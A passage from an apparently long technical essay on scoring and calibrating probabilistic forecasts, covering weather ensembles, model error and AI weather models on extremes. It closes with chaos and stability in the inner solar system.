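The scores can also rank two imperfect forecasters differently. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that the Brier score penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally, while the logarithmic score penalises overconfidence more. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and one forecaster says 98% and another says 81%. The first has the better expected Brier score, because 98% is 8 percentage points out and 81% is 9. The second has the better expected logarithmic score, because its expected penalty exceeds that of a 90% forecast by 0.04 bits, compared with 0.12 bits for the first.

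The CRPS penalizes large misses less severely than the logarithmic score does. For a bell-curve forecast with a standard deviation of 1 °C, increasing the miss from 5 °C to 10 °C roughly doubles the CRPS, from 4.4 to 9.4 °C, but nearly quadruples the logarithmic penalty. The logarithmic score is therefore more informative when the difference between a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk matters, but a few extreme misses are more likely to dominate its average than an average CRPS.

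### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A poor Brier score may mean that the forecaster's percentages are wrong, that the forecaster can't tell one day from another, or simply that the weather is hard to predict. In 1973 Murphy separated these three effects. Suppose the forecaster uses only a few distinct probabilities. Let n_k be the number of times the forecaster states P_k, f_k the frequency of the event on those occasions, f its frequency over all N occasions. Then

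Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(P_k − f_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term, *reliability* or calibration error, is zero if the event happens as often as the forecaster says it will. The second, *resolution*, is large if the event is much more common after some forecasts than after others. It has a minus sign because more resolution improves the score. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on how common the event is.

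Suppose a forecaster says 20% on 100 days, of which 10 are wet, and 80% on another 100 days, of which 60 are wet. The overall frequency of rain is 35%, and the terms are

0.025 − 0.0625 + 0.2275 = 0.19

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each term is a score or a difference between scores. If we replace the stated 20% and 80% with the observed frequencies of 10% and 60%, the Brier score falls from 0.19 to 0.165. This drop of 0.025 is the reliability term. A forecaster who says 35% every day scores 0.2275, which is the uncertainty term. The corrected forecasts score 0.0625 lower than that, and this difference is the resolution term.

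The correction in this example requires only a record of past forecasts. As the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain, statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability, but it can't improve resolution. Relabelling every 80% forecast as 60% doesn't show which of those days will be wet. Identifying them takes new information, such as better observations or a better model.

The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare Brier scores between places. Where rain falls on 5% of days, someone who always forecasts a 5% chance scores 0.0475, which is far better than the forecaster in the example, but shows no skill. Gneiting and Raftery warn that comparing different sets of forecasts can confuse the forecaster's performance with the predictability of the weather.

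The measured resolution also depends on the choice of reference. Siegert analysed 27 years of forecasts of average European summer temperature, made one to three months ahead. Their CRPS was 0.138 °C, compared with 0.22 °C for climatology. But summers had been getting warmer, and a simple statistical forecast based on the previous summer scored 0.18 °C. Using this forecast as the reference instead of climatology reduced the resolution from 0.079 to 0.043 °C, so nearly half of the apparent resolution was available without a weather model.

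### Reliability diagrams

A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency of an event against the stated probability. For a calibrated forecaster, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. If the points follow a line flatter than the diagonal, the forecaster is overconfident, because the event happens less often than stated when the probability is high and more often when it is low. A steeper line means the forecaster is underconfident. A horizontal line means the forecasts have no resolution.

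Brier's paper contains an early version of the diagram in the form of a table, based on 85 forecasts of rain.

| Stated probability of rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

Rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, so the forecasts had some resolution. But most of the probabilities were too high, and Brier recommended that the forecaster adjust the scale. With only 85 forecasts in five groups, the percentages are uncertain. Forecasts in a very small group can look poorly calibrated by chance, so a reliability diagram should show how many forecasts each point represents.

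A forecaster who always quotes the base rate has a single point on the diagonal of a reliability diagram. These forecasts have perfect calibration and zero resolution, so their Brier score equals the uncertainty term. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that reliable forecasts are easy to make if they don't have to be informative. For example, a calibrated 26% chance of rain for every March day doesn't help someone choose which day to paint a fence.

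Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. *Sharpness* is a forecast's confidence, whether or not it is justified. A forecaster needs real information to make forecasts that are both sharp and calibrated.

### One signal at increasing lead times

The information that remains at a given lead time limits how sharp a calibrated forecast can be. Let X be the outcome, such as a week's average temperature, measured in standard deviations from normal. Let s be today's signal for that week, measured in the same way, and let r be the correlation between s and X over many past forecasts. As lead time increases, r falls towards zero.

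If X and s follow bell curves jointly, then once the signal is known, the outcome follows a bell curve with

mean = rs and standard deviation = √(1 − r²)

The probability of an above-normal outcome is

Φ( rs / √(1 − r²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table is for a signal one standard deviation above normal (s = 1). It compares the expected Brier penalty of this probability with that of a forecaster who always says 100%.

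| Correlation r | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of above normal | Penalty, calibrated | Penalty, always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 77% | 0.175 | 0.227 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 58% | 0.243 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Forecasting the base rate of 50% gives a penalty of 0.25 in every row. At r = 0.95, a forecaster who claims certainty receives almost no penalty. At r = 0.6, the conventional limit of a useful weather map, claiming certainty still scores better than forecasting the base rate, but clearly worse than forecasting 77%. Once r falls below 0.56, the chance of an above-normal outcome is under 75%, and claiming certainty scores worse than forecasting the base rate.

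At r = 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.42 for a forecast of certainty, 0.243 for the calibrated forecast and 0.25 for the base rate. The signal still has some value, but only to a forecaster who gives a probability of 58%. The logarithmic score ranks the forecasts in the same order but penalizes overconfidence more heavily. Its expected penalty is 0.98 bits for the calibrated forecast, 1 bit for the base rate, 2.8 bits for a forecast of 99% and infinite for a forecast of 100%.

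These penalties apply to a single signal strength. Across all signal strengths, the resolution of the calibrated forecasts is arcsin(r²)/(2π), with the angle in radians. It falls from 0.179 at r = 0.95 to 0.059 at r = 0.6 and 0.006 at r = 0.2. The forecasts remain perfectly calibrated, so the loss of skill is entirely a loss of resolution.

### Shrinking towards the base rate

As information decays with lead time, a forecaster should move each probability towards the base rate. In the example, the forecast mean shrinks from s towards zero, while the standard deviation grows to its climatological value. The right amount of shrinkage depends on r, which the forecaster can estimate from past forecasts, separately for each lead time.

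Seasonal forecasts usually divide outcomes into three equally likely categories, so the base rate is 33% rather than 50%. *Estimation of seasonal precipitation tercile-based categorical probabilities from ensembles* (Tippett, Barnston and Robertson, 2006) used bell curves in this way for such forecasts. With the same signal as before, the probability of the highest category falls from 95% at r = 0.95 to 58% at r = 0.6, 41% at r = 0.2 and 33% at r = 0.

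Shrinkage can make a forecaster more certain about a rare event, because longer lead times reduce only the confidence that comes from the forecast, not the confidence that comes from the base rate. Suppose extreme heat occurs 2% of the time and the signal is two standard deviations above normal. The probability of extreme heat is then 31% at r = 0.95, 14% at r = 0.6, 5% at r = 0.2 and 2% at r = 0. A forecaster who sees the signal a day ahead should be only 69% sure that the extreme heat won't occur, while one looking far ahead should be 98% sure.

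The correlation r is an average over many occasions, so a ten-day forecast with an unusually small ensemble spread may deserve more confidence than a typical seven-day one. Spread matters less for seasonal rainfall. Tippett and colleagues examined 53 years of simulations with 79 members and found that the probabilities differed from the base rate mainly because the forecast mean shifted, while changes in spread had little effect. They also calculated that, when there is little signal, fitting a bell curve to 24 members estimates these probabilities as accurately as counting outcomes among 40 members.

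### Calibration in the first hours and days

Calibration is often worse in the first hours and days than later, even though the early forecasts are more accurate. ECMWF's yearly assessment, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025), tested how well ensemble spread predicts forecast error. At day 1, the global models examined were only moderately good at predicting which forecasts would have large errors. By day 6 they generally captured the variation in error well, and ECMWF's ensemble was the closest to calibration. Its average spread matched its error well for the 500-millibar height in winter 2024–25, but for temperature about 1.5 km up it was more overconfident than in previous years.

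*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar change with lead time. From day 3 onwards, the spread–skill ratio of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was within a few percent of the ideal value of 1 for every main variable except temperature near the ground. For that variable, the ratio at day 1 was 1.97, which would mean nearly twice as much spread as error. But this figure comes from using ERA5 as the truth, and the ratios at short lead times changed most when ECMWF's own analysis replaced it. Measured calibration depends heavily on the reference data when forecast errors are small.

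Another test is the *rank histogram*, which counts how often the observation falls below all the members, between each neighbouring pair, or above them all. A calibrated ensemble has a flat histogram. If the histogram is U-shaped, the observation falls outside the ensemble too often, so the ensemble is overconfident. In *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025), a machine-learning ensemble had U-shaped histograms for forecasts six hours ahead, but they gradually flattened by days 10 to 15. The histograms of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble changed in much the same way.

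The overconfidence at six hours can be avoided. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* also tested its own machine-learning ensemble. If that ensemble were well calibrated, its two outermost ranks would together contain 4% of cases. They contained 3.1–5.5% at day 1, depending on the variable, and 4.6–5.2% at day 10.

Good calibration is easier to achieve at day 15 than at day 1. By day 15 the ensemble members have spread out almost to climatology, so any ensemble with a realistic climate will be nearly calibrated, just as a forecaster who quotes the base rate is. At day 1 an ensemble has to represent small errors that differ from place to place.

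Thunderstorm forecasts can be overconfident even an hour or two ahead. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) gives reliability diagrams for each of the first three hours. Its machine-learning model, StormScope, and the physics-based ensemble WoFS both had too little spread at the longer lead times. NowcastNet, another machine-learning model, was severely overconfident at every lead time.

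### Statistical correction and the loss of resolution

Forecasters can correct much of this miscalibration. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* found that statistical correction improved UK temperature forecasts from both the Met Office's global physics-based ensemble and AIFS-CRPS at all lead times, by similar amounts. But blending two calibrated forecasts doesn't always give a calibrated one. Suppose the base rate is 50% and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 80%. Combining their evidence gives 94%, but averaging their forecasts still gives 80%. It can therefore help to correct forecasts both before and after blending.

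*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) compares two machine-learning ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using temperatures over land in 2022. Both beat the raw physics-based ensemble on every proper score at every lead time, but they beat a statistically corrected version by less. Part of their advantage over the raw ensemble therefore came from better calibration, which statistical correction can also provide. Both stayed well calibrated on predictable and unpredictable days, although one of them, WeatherGen, was slightly overconfident when it predicted a large spread.

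Forecasts eventually lose their resolution as lead time grows, and correction can't restore it. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) corrected forecasts of African rainfall against three sets of observations. For June to September, the hardest season to forecast, ECMWF's physics-based forecasts lost their resolution at five to seven days. GraphCast, GenCast and FGN kept theirs for longer, and became worse than climatology only at seven to nine days. These limits are much shorter than the roughly two-week limit for large-scale weather patterns outside the tropics.

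Ensembles may sometimes be underconfident beyond two weeks. Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts*, examined 100-member forecasts from 80 start dates between 2001 and 2020. Daily forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation were generally reliable, within the uncertainty of such a small sample. But for winter averages over days 16–45, the ensemble mean's correlation with reality was about 1.5 times its correlation with the ensemble's own members. The two correlations would be equal if the real weather behaved like another member. This suggests that the ensemble contained a real signal but made it too weak, so its probabilities stayed too close to the base rate.

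Roberts and Vitart also checked a much larger set of 3,120 forecasts going back to 1959, made with ten members and a coarser version of the model. In that set, daily forecasts of the oscillation were well calibrated and the ratio was close to 1 at all sub-seasonal lead times. The evidence that the forecasts are underconfident therefore comes mainly from the smaller, more recent sample, which has too few start dates (80) to settle the question.

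## When the forecast probabilities are wrong

A faulty model can make an ensemble's probabilities badly wrong without making its members disagree. If the members differ only in their starting states, they sample the *initial error*, which is the difference between the estimated and the true starting state. But they all have the same *model error*, which is any difference between the model's rules and those of the real system.

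Suppose a model cools the ground too slowly at night, so its four-day forecasts for one valley are 3 °C too warm. In one forecast, the ensemble has a mean of 3 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C, while the correct distribution has the same standard deviation but a mean of 0 °C. The ensemble therefore gives a 0.1% chance of frost when the correct probability is 50%. Running 5,000 members instead of 50 would estimate the 0.1% more precisely but would not correct the bias.

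Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, ECMWF's ensemble predicted landfall in New York, while NCEP's predicted that the storm would move out to sea. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017) cites this as a case in which the choice of model mattered more than uncertainty about the starting state. The two centres start from different estimates of the initial state of the atmosphere, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the models.

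In principle, a search over starting states can distinguish model error from the effects of chaos. *Shadowing the rotating annulus. Part I* (2019) describes looking for the longest model trajectory that stays consistent with the observations, allowing for their noise. If no starting state produces such a trajectory, the problem is model error.

### How much weather forecast error comes from the model

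For short lead times, the forecast error is approximately

e(t) ≈ M(t)e(0) + d(t)

where e(0) is the initial error, M(t) describes how the dynamics stretch and rotate it, and d(t) is the *drift*, the model error that has built up by time t. Orrell (2002), in *Role of the metric in forecast error growth*, estimated the drift by restarting the model from the analysis every few hours and adding up the errors of these short forecasts. If they point in random directions, their sum grows like a random walk, in proportion to the square root of time. The resulting curve is steep at first and then flattens, whereas exponential growth curves upwards.

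Whether chaos or model error caused most of the forecast error seemed to depend on how researchers measured it. Errors in the 500-millibar height doubled in 1.5 days or less, which suggested that chaos caused most of the error. But in 2001 Orrell and colleagues used total energy, which combines errors in wind and temperature at all levels, and found that model error accounted for most of the forecast error out to three days.

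Orrell reconciled the results with a version of the two-scale Lorenz 96 model. The "real" system had random forcing, mostly in the small, fast variables, that the forecast model lacked. Lorenz's 1982 method of comparing forecasts started a day apart gave a doubling time of just under two days for the large variables and just over three for the small ones. When Orrell perturbed only the large variables, their errors hardly grew. The rapid growth came from model error in the small variables. The one-day forecasts already contained this error, and it then spread to the large variables.

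If the 500-millibar height behaves like the large variables, its short doubling time exaggerates the role of chaos. A preliminary test of ECMWF's model using total energy gave a doubling time of about three days. At that rate, an initial error would grow about tenfold in ten days, compared with a hundredfold if it doubled every 1.5 days.

The shape of the error curve is weaker evidence, because a perfect model would also produce a flattening curve if small errors grew faster than large ones. Orrell argued that the square-root shape would then be a coincidence, and that nobody had observed growth rates changing so drastically. Later work has weakened the second point. Selz and Craig's tiny perturbations grew explosively for half a day before slowing, and studies that compared a model with itself also found extra growth when errors were small. *Interpreting Forecast Error Growth and Saturation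 Curves* argues that even a perfect model in which small errors eventually die out can produce every kind of error curve seen in practice.

Other evidence still points to a large role for model error. Nabergall and colleagues say meteorologists widely accept that it dominates, and argue that forecasts could not otherwise have improved so quickly. ECMWF's machine-learning forecasts have lower errors than its physics-based ones when both start from similar analyses, though smoothing explains part of the gain. No single percentage split between model error and initial error is likely to hold for every variable and lead time. An error the model makes in the first six hours also acts as an initial error for the rest of the forecast, and chaos amplifies it.

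### Two nearly identical maps

*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that model error is a worse problem than chaos. Forecasters can allow for an uncertain starting state by issuing probabilities, but if the model is also wrong, those probabilities may mislead. The paper calls this the *hawkmoth effect*, after the butterfly effect.

Their example is a pond whose fish population, as a fraction of its maximum, changes each week. One forecaster, the Freshman, uses the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x). The true rule is

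x → (1 − ε)4x(1 − x) + (16ε/5)x(1 − 2x² + x³), with ε = 0.1

When the logistic map gives y for the next state, the true rule gives y − 0.02y(1 − y), so the two never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step. Starting from exactly 0.400, the logistic map gives 0.520 after three steps and the true rule gives 0.516. After ten steps, the logistic map gives 0.298 and the true rule gives 0.877. Because the starting state is exact, the whole difference comes from the model.

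Frigg and colleagues then ran an ensemble of 1,024 starting values under both rules and counted how many fell into each of 32 equal intervals. The two distributions were similar after two and four steps but hardly overlapped after eight. The Freshman's ensemble gave high probabilities to values that the pond would not take. In 2,048 repetitions with different starting values, the distributions agreed after eight steps in about a quarter of the runs and were about as far apart as in the first example in almost half.

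Even the four-step forecasts, which looked good, could bankrupt someone who used them to set odds. The Freshman opens a casino that takes bets on the population four steps ahead and pays odds equal to 1 divided by the forecast probability. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each. Every round, each bets a tenth of their money on outcomes whose forecast probabilities fall within one range, such as 1/16 to 1/8, and none knows anything that the casino doesn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven have increased their money at least tenfold and two are broke. Frigg and colleagues repeated the game with 2,048 starting distributions, giving each casino £1 million. Most of the casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond 40.

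At long odds, underestimating a probability can be very expensive. If the casino quotes 1% for an outcome whose true chance is 5%, it pays out £5 on average for every £1 staked, a loss of £4. If it quotes 5% for an outcome whose true chance is 1%, it pays out 20p on average and gains only 80p.

### The reply, and what each side must assume

Frigg and colleagues generalise from the pond by appealing to *structural stability*. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if a small change to its equations changes its trajectories only a little. They cite proofs that not all systems are close to a structurally stable one, and conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should show that it is structurally stable. They acknowledge that they have only a plausibility argument, not a proof, that the probabilities will diverge.

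Nabergall and colleagues reply that a lack of structural stability means only that some nearby model behaves differently, and the difference may be slight. It doesn't imply that most nearby models go badly wrong, or that any do so quickly. The theorems also concern maps in which each state has only one possible predecessor, so they don't cover the logistic map, which sends both 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.84.

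They also object to measuring closeness by the largest one-step difference. They prove that a modeller can add a little of almost any function to a map and the result still counts as close by this measure, so it is no surprise that some "close" models behave very differently. Nothing shows that the errors in real weather or climate models resemble the error in the pond model. They conclude that researchers have to examine each case separately.

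Their criticism of the stability argument seems right, but the demonstration doesn't depend on that argument. Ordinary chaos is enough, because it amplifies the model's first small error just as it would an initial error. The slopes of the two maps in the pond example agree to within 2% everywhere between 0 and 1, so the example isn't an artifact of measurement either. Nabergall and colleagues show that the difference between the maps becomes large outside that range, but the population never leaves it.

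The example depends on a very narrow starting ensemble. The one-step model error averages about 0.0025, and two ensembles can remain separate after eight doublings only if they start narrower than roughly that. If the starting value had been uncertain by 0.02, both ensembles would have covered most of the range by then and looked similar. Frigg and colleagues found that the distributions were similar again after 16 and 32 steps, although they warn that this need not happen in other systems.

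Their claim that "only the slightest" model error compromises a forecast is therefore too strong unless it specifies a lead time. In the pond, halving the model error makes the forecast go wrong about one step later, as halving an initial error would. *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (Frigg and Smith, 2022) maintains that the criticisms fail, but it makes the claim only for structurally unstable models.

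The casino also never learns from its losses. A weather service can compare its forecasts with thousands of outcomes, and would notice if events it gave a 1% chance were happening 5% of the time. Frigg and colleagues say that forecasters outside the thought experiment can't tell when model probabilities are misleading, except perhaps in systems that return to similar states. Their warning therefore applies most strongly to forecasts without a comparable record of outcomes, such as the UK's 2009 climate projections of the temperature on London's hottest day in 2080.

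### Storms and records outside the training data

Unprecedented weather is a practical test of this, because forecasters have no record of it. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues created such events artificially. They trained separate versions of FourCastNet, a machine-learning weather model, on ERA5 data for 1979–2015. One version used all the data, and the others used data with Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones removed, either worldwide or from only the North Atlantic or western Pacific.

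The researchers then tested the models on Category 5 storms from 2018–2023. All the versions were similarly accurate for global weather, so average scores did not show that a model trained without strong storms could not forecast the Category 5 ones accurately. Models trained on strong storms in one ocean basin showed some promise in forecasting them in another.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) used real records to compare the machine-learning models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. A record was any later value more extreme than all ERA5 values from 1979–2017 for the same land point and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with every point and time counted separately.

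The machine-learning models were mostly more accurate across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost all lead times. The results for 2018 were similar. The machine-learning models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and this underestimate grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues infer that these models have something like a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

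The linear pattern alone doesn't show this, because all three models aim to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, and even a perfect forecast of the mean falls short of extremes. In the previous section's bell-curve example, where the signal has correlation r with the outcome, the average shortfall is (1 − r²)x when the outcome is x. With r = 0.95, that is about a tenth of the anomaly, so the shortfall grows with the size of the extreme. Zhang and colleagues also compared cases in which both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record. HRES still did better, which is harder to explain in this way, but there were far fewer such cases.

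Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that comparing a forecast of the mean with a single physical run is unfair, and that researchers should compare ensembles instead. They compared ensemble forecasts of heat records over land in 2022, using the same 1979–2017 baseline. WeatherGen is the operational version of GenCast, and WeatherNext 2 is based on FGN.

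| Ensemble | Brier score improvement for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member | Observed records per forecast record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based, raw | – | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ECMWF physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The improvements are relative to the raw physics-based ensemble, and they depend partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. The table uses ECMWF's operational analysis, which had 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5 had 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the machine-learning ensembles improved on the physics-based one by 7% and 10% at that lead time. Even so, about half of the station records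 were hotter than every member of the machine-learning ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one.

For heat, then, ensembles do not show the disadvantage that Zhang and colleagues found. The results for tropical cyclones are less reassuring. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles on 178 cyclones. FGN predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. ERA5, on which both models were trained, also underestimates the strongest winds.

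### Several models, random terms and recalibration

Combining models helps if their errors differ. If M models have errors of the same typical size σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average of their forecasts has a mean-square error of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

When the correlation between models' errors is ρ = 0.5, averaging ten models reduces the typical error by 26%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 29%. Zhang and colleagues found that machine-learning models tended to make mistakes on the same records, perhaps because they learned from the same data. FGN combines four independently trained networks, but the cyclone winds it forecasts are still too weak. Frigg and colleagues argue that nobody can list all possible models or say how much weight each deserves, so a weighted average may leave out the truth.

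Random terms such as those in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble increase the spread but don't necessarily move the ensemble's centre. In the valley with the 3 °C warm bias, doubling the standard deviation to 2 °C raises the forecast chance of frost from 0.1% to 7%, still far below the correct 50%.

Recalibration on past forecasts can remove that bias completely if it is the same every night. But if the model is 3 °C too warm on one night in ten and correct on the rest, an average correction of 0.3 °C makes nine nights slightly worse and hardly helps on the tenth. The correction then has to depend on the weather situation, and each situation needs its own record of past forecasts.

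Wrong probabilities are harder to detect when events are rare. If 1,000 independent forecasts of 1% are correct, a forecaster should expect ten events, give or take three, which is enough to detect a large error. If the forecasts are of 0.1%, the expected number is only one, so an error of the same relative size is harder to detect.

Correcting an ensemble can replace underforecasting of extremes with overforecasting. Wessel and colleagues produced the corrected ensemble in the table using the bell-curve correction described earlier, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. Before correction, 48% more heat records occurred than the ensemble had forecast. Afterwards, the ensemble forecast 39% more than occurred. For milder extremes, those in the hottest tenth of the climatological range, the ratio of observed to forecast events fell from 1.14 to 0.89. The correction still improved the Brier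 score for records. The overforecasting probably occurred because the bell curve gave too much probability to extreme heat.

### Wider tails where the record is thin

A forecaster who doesn't trust a model's smallest probabilities can set a minimum and raise any lower probability to it. Frigg and colleagues tried this in the casino. The number of winning gamblers fell from seven to two with a minimum of 5%, to one with 10%, and to none with 20%. But the resulting numbers are no longer probabilities. If the model gives 95% for an event and 5% against it, a 20% minimum raises the 5% to 20%, and the two numbers add up to 115% instead of 100%. Frigg and colleagues leave open how people should make decisions with such numbers.

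Mixing the model's forecast with climatology keeps the sum of the probabilities at one. If frost occurs on 30% of nights in the valley, giving climatology a weight of 10% raises a 0.1% forecast of frost to about 3%. This limits the penalty for a bad miss, but it makes good forecasts less sharp and doesn't help with events that are absent from the climatological record.

An event can also be missing from the record without being extremely rare. An event with a 7% chance each year has about a 6% probability of never occurring in 39 independent years, the length of the 1979–2017 baseline. Forecasters therefore need physical reasoning or simulations to judge how likely unrecorded events are.

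Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, generated such cases from real storms. They made small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until their model turned it towards the US East Coast on a track like Sandy's. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 millibars lower than Sandy's. They found similar possibilities for four other Atlantic hurricanes. Planners can use these storms to test flood defences, and developers can add them to training data. But because the search deliberately steers storms towards disaster, the simulations don't show how likely such storms are.

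## The same question for planetary orbits and human affairs

Weather forecasters have good but imperfect equations and thousands of outcomes to check them against. Astronomers have much better equations for the planets, but only one solar system to test long forecasts on. People who forecast wars or elections have no trusted equations. As with the weather, the details of planetary orbits become unpredictable long before their general shape does. Forecasts of human affairs also become less accurate with lead time, but nobody has shown that chaos is the cause.

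### Chaos among the inner planets

Jacques Laskar reported in *A numerical experiment on the chaotic behaviour of the Solar System* (1989) that Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars move chaotically. A direct simulation of their motion around the Sun needed time steps of about half a day. Laskar averaged out that motion and derived equations for the slow changes in the shape and tilt of the orbits. The equations had 153,824 terms but allowed steps of 500 years, so a computer could cover 200 million years in a few hours. In 1992 Sussman and Wisdom confirmed his estimate of how fast errors grow with a direct simulation of 100 million years.

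Small errors grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, in roughly five million years. This period, the *Lyapunov time*, is 1/λ in the horizon formula. For an initial error of 15 m in the Earth's position and a tolerance of 150 million km, the Earth's distance from the Sun, the formula gives

T = 5 million years × ln(150 million km / 15 m) ≈ 115 million years

| Time ahead | Error that starts at 15 m |
|---|---|
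| 1,000 years | 15.003 m |
| 1 million years | 18 m |
| 10 million years | 110 m |
| 50 million years | 330 km |
| 100 million years | 7 million km |
| 115 million years | 150 million km |

In *Is the Solar System stable?*, Laskar (2012) rounds the error's growth to a factor of ten every ten million years, so the error reaches 150 million km after 100 million years. The rounding changes the error at 100 million years by a factor of twenty, but changes the forecast horizon by only 15 million years.

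Over a few centuries, chaos adds almost nothing to the error in a planet's predicted position. Errors from other sources, such as a slightly wrong orbital period, grow only in proportion to time. Astronomers can therefore predict planetary positions centuries ahead very accurately, but they can't use the same equations to predict where the Earth will be in its orbit 150 million years from now.

Halving the initial error extends the forecast horizon by about 3.5 million years. The eight planets have no equivalent of the atmosphere's ever smaller and faster eddies, so each further halving adds the same amount, at least until disturbances from outside the model become the main source of error.

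### Why the orbits stay stable for so long

Mercury's orbit has an estimated half-life of 30–40 billion years, the time by which it would have a 50% chance of becoming unstable, even though the inner planets have a Lyapunov time of only five million years. To find out why the two timescales differ so much, Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023), in *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System*, calculated a whole set of Lyapunov exponents instead of only the largest. They used a simplified model in which the outer planets follow fixed, regular patterns, and computed 150 solutions from nearly identical starting states.

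The exponents covered two orders of magnitude. Errors in the slowest-changing quantities took about 500 million years to grow by a factor of e. Mogavero and colleagues traced this to combinations of the orbits' shapes and tilts that the strongest gravitational interactions leave unchanged. Only weak interactions alter these combinations, so they drift very slowly and limit how much the orbits can change. In systems of this general kind, nearby trajectories separate mainly in where each planet is in its cycles, and much less in how elongated or tilted the orbits become.

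Forecasters can therefore lose the Earth's position after 100 million years and still be confident that its orbit will be nearly circular.

### Mercury's 1% chance of instability

*Eccentricity* measures how elongated an orbit is, from 0 for a circle to nearly 1 for a very long ellipse. Mercury's is about 0.2 today, and it would have to exceed 0.7 for Mercury to collide with Venus. In 2008 Laskar and his colleague Gastineau simulated the next five billion years 2,501 times, each from a different starting state that agreed with what astronomers know about the planets. They reported in 2009 that Mercury's orbit became highly elongated in about 1% of the runs, and that these runs often ended in a collision with Venus or the Sun.

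In one run, the disturbance spread to all four inner planets after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau then computed 201 variations of that run. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them and Venus hit the Earth in 18. These numbers apply only once a rare instability is under way, so they aren't the odds of the Earth being hit.

Nobody can tell whether the real solar system will stay stable for five billion years or eject Mercury. According to *Reduced solar quadrupole moment compensates for lack of asteroids* (2025), moving Mercury's starting position by a few centimetres can change the outcome. Counting the trajectories that stay stable gives a forecast of about 99% for stability, and measuring Mercury's position a little better won't change that forecast.

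One percent of 2,501 is only 25 runs, so chance could easily have moved the estimate by a fifth. *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pooled two new sets of 2,750 runs with two earlier sets, for a total of 9,601. The chance of instability was about 0.1% by three billion years from now and 1% by five billion, growing nearly tenfold every two billion years. Extrapolating back from a curve that fits the results from 1.3 billion years onwards gives odds of about 1 in 9,000 for the next billion years.

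Past outcomes can't show whether a 1% forecast for the solar system is calibrated, so confidence in it has to come from the equations. The four sets of runs agreed even though they treated the Moon, Pluto and the Sun's slightly flattened shape differently. But leaving out general relativity raises the chance of instability from 1% to about 60%. Relativity makes Mercury's orbit rotate slightly faster, at 5.58 arcseconds a year instead of 5.15. This moves it further from a resonance with Jupiter's orbit, which rotates at 4.25 arcseconds a year. A small error in the equations can therefore change the odds far more than any error in the starting positions.

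Programmers also have to test their methods by comparing statistics, because individual trajectories become unrelated after about 100 million years. *Mean-element Parareal* (2026) compares a conventional method with a new one that divides a simulation's time span among processors. Over a billion years, Mercury's highest eccentricity averaged 0.316 in 16 runs of the new method and 0.324 in the conventional runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

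### Passing stars and the death of the Sun

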